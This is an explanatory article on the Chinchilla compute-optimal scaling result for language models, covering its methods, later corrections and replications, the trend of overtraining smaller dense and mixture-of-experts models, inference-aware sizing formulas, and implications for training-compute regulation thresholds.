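# How the Chinchilla result changed the way language models are sized and trained

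## What did the Chinchilla paper find, and what did it change first?

The Chinchilla result concerns how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the leading language models of the day were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computing. They built a model called Chinchilla to test the claim.

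The paper has 22 authors and marks four of them as equal contributors: Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre. People usually cite the work under Hoffmann's name because he is listed first. He later worked at the start-up Inflection AI, and in April 2024 Microsoft named him head of its new AI hub in London (Microsoft, 2024).

### Size, text and computing

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The model calculates its predictions using many adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. D is the number of tokens in the training run.

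The cost of a run follows almost directly from N and D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so one pass through the model costs about 2N operations. Training also requires a pass backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N operations per training token, and for the whole run

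C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ of them by this formula. Running a finished model for its users, known as inference, needs no backward pass. It costs about 2N per token, so a model of half the size costs half as much to run for as long as anybody uses it.

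### Two answers to one question

A laboratory usually knows before training how many chips it can use and for how long, which fixes its compute budget, C. Doubling the parameters then halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. A very large model trained on very little text predicts badly because its training has barely begun, and a very small one does so however long it trains. The lowest loss for the budget comes from a size in between, and a model of that size is called compute-optimal.

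Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential estimate of how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore train a model roughly 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Large models reached a given loss with fewer examples, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off. Developers followed this approach, and most large models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

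Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from more than 400 training runs that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) for a tenfold increase in compute. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times as large trained on 6.5 times as much text, whereas equal scaling increases both about 32 times.

The DeepMind team attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule and the size of the models in the earlier experiments. The learning rate controls how much a model's parameters change at each training step. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the loss is lowest when this decrease ends at about the same time as the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a single schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and recorded losses partway through. Those losses were higher than shorter runs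 with properly timed schedules would have reached, and the DeepMind team argued that this helped skew the result in favour of larger models. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million and the largest had 16 billion. The curve of best achievable loss bends slightly as compute grows, so a straight line fitted to small models gives inaccurate predictions for large ones.

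### Three ways to find the optimum

The first method uses training curves. The team took models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, over lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. They then fitted a power law, N ∝ C^a, where N is the number of parameters and C is compute. The exponent a was 0.50, so the best model size grows as the square root of compute, and so does the best amount of training text. For the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters, the fitted line gives a best size of 67 billion.

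A more direct approach is to fix the compute budget and vary the model size. The researchers chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough tokens to use up the budget. Loss plotted against size then forms a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models trained on too little text on the other. The team called these curves isoFLOP profiles, fitted a parabola to each, and took its lowest point as the optimal size. They found that the optimal size grows as compute to the power of 0.49, and estimated it at 63 billion parameters for Gopher's budget.

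The third method is an equation for the loss at any size and any amount of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Fitting the equation to the final losses of the runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

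Substituting D = C/(6N) makes the loss depend on N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the best model size, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that size, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which would be the square root of C if α and β were equal. The published fit gave an exponent of 0.46 and a best size of only 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

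The three methods' estimates of the best model size ranged widely, from 40 to 67 billion parameters, and the lowest later proved to be an error. Even so, all three were at most a quarter of Gopher's size.

### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

If model size and training data both grow as the square root of compute, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. Under Kaplan's exponents, the ratio falls to about a third of its previous value with every tenfold rise in compute. A table in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* extends the paper's first method to a range of model sizes: 20.2 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters, 205.1 billion tokens for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion tokens for a trillion. All of these are close to 20 tokens per parameter.

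With D = 20N, the cost formula becomes C = 120N², so the compute budget alone determines the model's size. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule is still used as a reference point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it with a warning that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget.

### The test against Gopher

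Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest in the isoFLOP experiments, so the projections extrapolated far beyond the data. To test them, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one large model, Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, and the team treated the two budgets as equal.

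On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on three of the four common-sense benchmarks on which the two could be compared.

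Besides its size and amount of data, Chinchilla differed from Gopher in having a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a more precise stored copy of the parameters during training and a slightly different mix of text. The team's small-scale trials showed that the changes to the optimiser set-up helped by themselves. Chinchilla's training data, four times as large, was also more likely to contain test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on plain text prediction. A smaller experiment better isolates the trade-off between size and data. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, Kaplan's recipe calls for 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method for 2.86 billion. The team trained one model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one performed better.

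A smaller model also takes less compute to use. Gopher needs about 560 billion operations per token, while Chinchilla needs about 140 billion and less memory. Hoffmann and colleagues named this as a benefit, and noted that the energy used to train a model is spread over its later use. But they minimised loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute used for inference. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to choose an even smaller model, and other researchers later included inference in the calculation.

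### How well the result has held

The third method's result differed from the other two because of a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data for 245 runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. They excluded five outliers, refitted the same equation and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

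They traced the difference to two faults. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The original authors confirmed this. The printed paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Correcting the fit strengthened the main finding. The faulty coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply about 20. For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected equation gives a best size of about 72 billion parameters, instead of 40 billion. Besiroglu's *Chinchilla scaling*, Epoch's post on the replication, lists several Epoch studies among the work that had already relied on the faulty coefficients.

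The replication also showed that the estimate is quite uncertain. DeepMind had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent in the third method, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. By their own fit, 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more.

The gap with Kaplan took a separate investigation. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its causes one at a time, in over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. With Kaplan's set-up, on a collection of web text called RefinedWeb, they measured a size exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before an adjustment brought it to 0.73.) Three corrections closed the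 gap:

- Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's last layer out of the compute count, an omission that hides about 10% of the cost in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent to 0.71.
- The warm-up, an opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, had the same length for every model. For small models it lasted longer than their whole ideal training run, so they needed extra tokens just to get out of it. A warm-up in proportion to model size brought the exponent to 0.60.
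- Choosing the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text per training step) and one further optimiser setting separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, DeepMind's figure.

Porian and colleagues also tested the change that Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. It lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final 0.50 came from runs whose learning rate never declined after warm-up. A declining rate lowers the loss but hardly changes which model size is best. Hoffmann's team therefore had the right exponent but a largely wrong explanation of why Kaplan's was different. Porian's runs were much smaller than Hoffmann's, but this matters less than it might because the flaws they found in Kaplan's method distort results most at small scale.

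A third check concerned the parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the DeepMind paper's counts for all 50 models differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They also distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding a fixed number to each count made the ratio rise or fall with compute. They concluded that practitioners can still rely on the rule.

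That conclusion concerns the analysis of DeepMind's runs, and other models and training text can give different numbers. Porian and colleagues mention a study by Hu and colleagues that favoured more tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that favoured fewer when the text was of higher quality. The evidence is stronger for increasing model size and data roughly together than for using 20 tokens per parameter.

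### The first models after the paper

Large training runs take months to prepare, so the first big models to come after the paper kept the old ratio of parameters to training tokens, with a late correction. BLOOM is a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters from the BigScience Workshop, an open research collaboration. Its designers estimated the best size from a fit in line with Kaplan's (*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, 2022). They had about 341 billion tokens of text and planned to use it once. When DeepMind's paper appeared during training, the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text in response (*BLOOM*, 2022). The 20-to-1 rule would have required a total of 3.5 trillion tokens.

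Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model, between May and July 2022. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) cite the DeepMind finding as their reason for training the model on as many tokens as possible in the 60 days they had the machines. They had chosen 130 billion parameters so that the finished model would run on a single server. In both projects, the finding led to training on some more text but didn't change the model's size.

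| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT (largest) | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
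| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |

By 2023 developers were publishing models that followed the new ratio of training tokens to parameters. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models for the chip maker Cerebras, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the ratio on the Pile, a public collection of text, and again found about 20 to be the most efficient. Small departures from the ratio raise the loss only slightly. A 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, trained on 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss only 0.3% above their trend. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes Falcon-180B as the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow DeepMind's recommendations.

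The Cerebras results also show a drawback of the rule. The 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model averaged 46% on seven common-sense and language tests. Pythia's model of nearly the same size averaged 51%, but used more than five times the training compute. The Cerebras model used its training compute more efficiently, but the two models take about the same compute to run, so a user would prefer Pythia's. Dey and colleagues advised future projects to consider expected inference as well as training compute when choosing a model's size. The Falcon developers were already training their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter.

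## Why did developers start to train past the compute-optimal point, and how far do they go?

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four models designed to perform as well as possible for what they cost to run. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) started from a target level of performance instead of a training budget. A large model may reach the target with the least training compute, but a smaller one can often reach it with longer training. A developer who expects many users should prefer the smaller model because it costs less to run. Sardana and colleagues later turned this argument into a formula.

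Overtraining means deliberately training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text.

### What LLaMA showed

The argument works only if a small model keeps improving long after its compute-optimal point. Touvron and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B, their smallest model at 6.7 billion parameters, was still improving after training on a trillion tokens, more than seven times what the 20-to-1 rule recommends.

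LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics processor. On MMLU it scored 46.9%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. This comparison overstates the case for overtraining, because GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, LLaMA-13B used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, so much of its advantage came from correcting GPT-3's imbalance between parameters and training tokens, and from newer data and design.

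The largest model, LLaMA-65B, roughly followed the Chinchilla rule, with about 21 training tokens per parameter. Its size and token count were close to Chinchilla's. It scored higher than Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests with published results for both models, but lower on MMLU, with 63.4% against 67.5%. Touvron and colleagues suggested that the MMLU score was lower because the training data included too few books and academic papers. LLaMA's data held 177 gigabytes of these, while Chinchilla and competing models had used up to two terabytes of books.

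LLaMA-7B illustrates the trade-off. Its training took 6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion operations, or about 4 × 10²² FLOPs. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same compute would train a model with about 18 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens, and that model would need 2.7 times as much compute per token to run. The larger model would predict text slightly better. With the corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss equation gives 2.07 for the larger model and 2.09 for LLaMA-7B, a gap of less than 1%. Both values are rough because the coefficients were fitted to DeepMind's models and text.

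### From 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion

Meta trained further past the compute-optimal point with each generation of Llama. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on 2 trillion tokens, and reports no sign of saturation in any model's loss. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta wrote in the announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*, that both had kept improving "log-linearly" up to that point, meaning that each doubling of the data brought roughly the same gain. Meta acknowledged that larger models could match them with less training compute, but said that people generally prefer smaller ones because they are much more efficient to run.

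Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than Chinchilla itself. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same compute would have trained a model with 77 billion parameters. After post-training, the later Llama 3.1 version scored 69.4% on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla, with about a ninth of the parameters. Better data and post-training also helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer run.

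Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta repeated DeepMind's isoFLOP experiment on its own data, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets of up to 10²² FLOPs. Meta then extrapolated to the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times the largest budget it had tested. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

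That is 39 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio but slightly below the 41 that Meta estimated to be optimal, so by Meta's estimate the flagship was not overtrained. With the same compute, the 20-to-1 rule would have given about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The researchers also found that their loss curves became flatter around the minimum as compute grew, so choosing a slightly wrong size would raise the loss very little. They trained only the smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal", and used the flagship to improve them during post-training.

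Other developers of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, have gone as far or further. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained three dense models on 22 trillion tokens, the smallest with 3.7 billion parameters (*K2-Horizon* (2026)).

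| Dense model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Times the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 |
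| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 28 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 1,220 | 61 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 billion | 22 trillion | about 680 | 34 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 6.9 billion | 22 trillion | about 3,200 | 160 |

Developers often train several sizes of a model on the same text, so the smallest tends to have the highest ratio of tokens to parameters. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, so it was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

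### Total and active parameters

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman measured the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found that it had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Recent models had reached about 400 tokens per parameter, or about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The first part of this rise only brought developers up to the optimum, because models such as BLOOM and GLM-130B started from two or three tokens per parameter in 2022.

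The ratio of training tokens to parameters in a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones, which are those used for a given token. Many layers in such a model contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter by the total count and 400 by the active count. For Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Epoch AI gives ratios of 15.5 and 484. Both models are close to the Chinchilla rule by the total count and far beyond it by the active count.

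In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters is the better guide to the compute needed for training and running the model, because only those parameters are used to process each token. Memory depends on the total number, since the server has to hold every expert. What the model can learn depends on both, but the Chinchilla experiments don't show how, because their main fits used dense models.

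One recent comparison suggests that inactive parameters contribute a great deal. The K2-Horizon team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, under 5 billion of them active, on the same 22 trillion tokens as its dense 32-billion-parameter model. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points on every benchmark. It also used a new form of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, so sparsity may not explain the whole result. Still, counting only active parameters, which gives 4,700 tokens per parameter, clearly makes the model seem smaller than it is.

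Most large open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. The figures below come from their developers' reports: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the LLM-jp-4 and K2-Horizon reports.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
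| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | about 2,460 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 364 |
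| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 to 5,600 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (2026) | 32 billion | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 330 | about 2,700 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 376 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two active counts because it uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. (Its total leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory, and its training tokens include images.)

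The largest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA and the K2-Horizon team were all trained on about 15 to 40 tokens per total parameter, as was Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller models in the table have much higher ratios. This resembles Meta's approach of keeping the flagship near the optimum and overtraining the rest, but it may be partly a coincidence, because every developer has a limited supply of good text, and a fixed supply gives a low ratio for any very large model.

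### Why models became smaller

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually publish the parameter counts of their closed models. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates them from the models' prices and response speeds. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, assumed that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, but by late 2024 it was selling GPT-4o for $10 per million and delivering 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user. Erdil compared this price and speed with the modeled cost of serving GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on rented chips, and concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, and he guessed that it had 400 billion.

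These estimates are rough because they depend on each company's profit margin, which outsiders don't know. Erdil said that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even then, GPT-4o would be far smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil credited the Chinchilla result with part of the change, since it implied that developers should build smaller models for the same compute. He gave at least as much weight to the surge in demand after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which made running models a large part of their cost and so favoured overtraining. Llama 3 70B, for example, took about ten times the training compute of Llama 2 70B but is no larger. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs or internal calculations of a large one. Reasoning models, which may write ten tokens of working for each token the user sees, made fast generation more valuable.

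His last cause, synthetic data, differs from the others because it can raise total compute while a model keeps an ordinary ratio of tokens to parameters. When a developer uses one model to write the training text for another, much of the compute goes into generating that text. In practice, synthetic data has also made overtraining easier. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon training text are synthetic, and without them the team would have had far less text for its long runs.

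The Chinchilla result can explain why developers moved from about two tokens per parameter to about 20, but not why they went on to several hundred. The most convincing reason for the later increase is the cost of running the models, because developers gave that reason themselves. The surge in demand after ChatGPT's release probably reinforced this reasoning more than it prompted it. Meta published the LLaMA argument only three months after the release and must have planned the models earlier.

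Demand on a company's own servers also doesn't explain open-weight models well, since other people pay to run many of the copies. Developers of open-weight models care about which machines the model will fit on. *K2-Horizon* lists phones as the target for its smallest model and consumer hardware for the next two. At the other end of the market, DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for software agents, which read far more text than they write, so it uses fewer parameters for reading.

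Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The switch to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once, and he thought larger models would make better use of long reasoning. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. The forecast was mainly about closed models, and nobody outside the companies can check it properly because the models' sizes aren't published.

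Open-weight models did grow again, but later than he expected. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1.6 trillion in 2026. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion, passed his figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then. Most of its competitors remained well below 1.8 trillion. Despite the growth in total size, these models need less compute per token than the largest earlier open-weight models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

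### Rules based on training compute

Some proposals for regulating AI limit training compute, on the assumption that it indicates how capable a model will be. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval for those above 10²². Overtraining does not avoid such a limit, because the 6ND formula includes every extra token, but it does let a developer just below the limit build a model that takes less compute to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. At 400, it is enough for about 20 billion, and the same chips can process roughly 4.5 times as many tokens with the smaller model.

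Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined whether models that take little compute to run undermine proposed training compute thresholds. He wrote it as a fellow with the MIRI team, and it is not the institute's official position. He estimated that models' active parameter counts, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, shrink to 0.58 times their previous value each year. Extra compute when a model is used can replace some training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. That is a ratio of about 14, although he describes the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. But the gains from more tokens levelled off, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given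 number of tokens, so he judged that the thresholds remain useful. He was less reassured about synthetic data. A small model that takes little compute to run can produce large amounts of worked reasoning for training a better model of similar size, and a limit on each training run may not count the compute used to produce that data. He found that the conditions for such a cycle are in place, but found no direct evidence that laboratories are running it.

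## How does counting the cost of use change the best model size?

Touvron and colleagues argued that heavy use favours a smaller model, but they gave no way to work out how much smaller. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana and Frankle (2024) showed how to calculate this. They presented a first version at a workshop in December 2023, when both worked at the AI company MosaicML. They published the full paper, with Jacob Portes and Sasha Doubov as co-authors, at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024.

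### Fixing the quality and minimising the compute

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and Frankle fix the loss and look for the lowest compute over the model's whole life:

minimise 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_inference, while L(N, D_train) stays at the chosen loss

The first term is the compute for training. The second is the compute for inference, where D_inference counts every token the model reads or writes for its users. Sardana, Portes and Doubov later defended this reversal in *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* as closer to how companies work, because a company will release a model only if it reaches a certain quality, and wants to reach that quality cheaply.

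If nobody uses the model, the second term disappears and the answer is a Chinchilla model. Otherwise the balance between parameters and data shifts. In Chinchilla's problem, the best size is the one at which αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Sardana and Frankle's equations rearrange to

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inference / 3D)

where D is the number of training tokens. The factor in brackets is lifetime compute divided by training compute. One per cent more parameters makes both training and inference 1% more expensive, while one per cent more training tokens adds only to the cost of training. Extra parameters must therefore reduce the loss by more to be worth having, and the best model has fewer of them. For a model that serves three times as many tokens as it was trained on, training and inference take equal compute, and one per cent more parameters has to reduce the loss by twice as much as one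 per cent more tokens.

Combining this condition with the fixed loss gives an equation for D that contains both D^−β and D^−(β+1). This equation has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and Frankle solved it numerically with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the lifetime demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same demand whatever their size, although Sardana and Frankle note that a smaller one may attract more because it answers faster. Finally, it assumes that loss is a fair measure of quality and that the fitted loss equation holds for models trained on far more tokens per parameter than most of DeepMind's.

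### The price of shrinking a model

Two earlier analyses had worked out how much extra training a smaller model needs. In April 2023, de Vries, in *Go smol or go home*, started from a compute-optimal model and asked how much more data a smaller one would need to reach the same loss. If k_N is the smaller model's size as a fraction of the original, the loss equation gives the factor by which the data must grow:

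k_D = [1 − (β/α) × (k_N^−α − 1)]^(−1/β)

The compute budget doesn't appear in this formula, so the trade-off is the same for large and small budgets. The extra training compute is small at first but rises quickly as the model shrinks. A model at 75% of the optimal size needs only 2.8% more compute. At half the optimal size, it needs about 2.4 times the data and 20% more compute, and at a quarter of the size it needs 188% more compute. De Vries concluded that the choice of size depends on how often people will run the model, but he didn't include the compute used to run it in the equation.

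Villalobos and Atkinson compared overtraining with other ways of trading training compute against inference compute in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a report for Epoch AI. They estimated that overtraining could cut the inference compute for each answer by at most 0.7 orders of magnitude, to about a fifth, and that this would take 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute, or about 16 times as much.

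A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, argues that companies should spend similar amounts on the two. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference can switch to 10 and 10 and give its users the same quality. The post cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the two already used similar amounts of compute. But the argument for equal spending depends on a one-for-one exchange, and de Vries's curve shows that for overtraining the rate changes with every reduction in model size.

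### A 13-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times as much data. Their loss equation gives these figures:

| | 13B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
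| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model saves 17% of the total. It takes about 7 × 10²¹ more operations to train but 12 billion fewer for each token served, so the savings offset the extra training after about 0.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI would serve that many in six days at the rate Altman gave.

The 13B baseline is trained on 44 tokens per parameter rather than the usual 20, because Sardana and Frankle used the original DeepMind fit of the loss equation. Under that fit, the best ratio rises with model size, to 52 for their 30B baseline and 61 for their 70B one.

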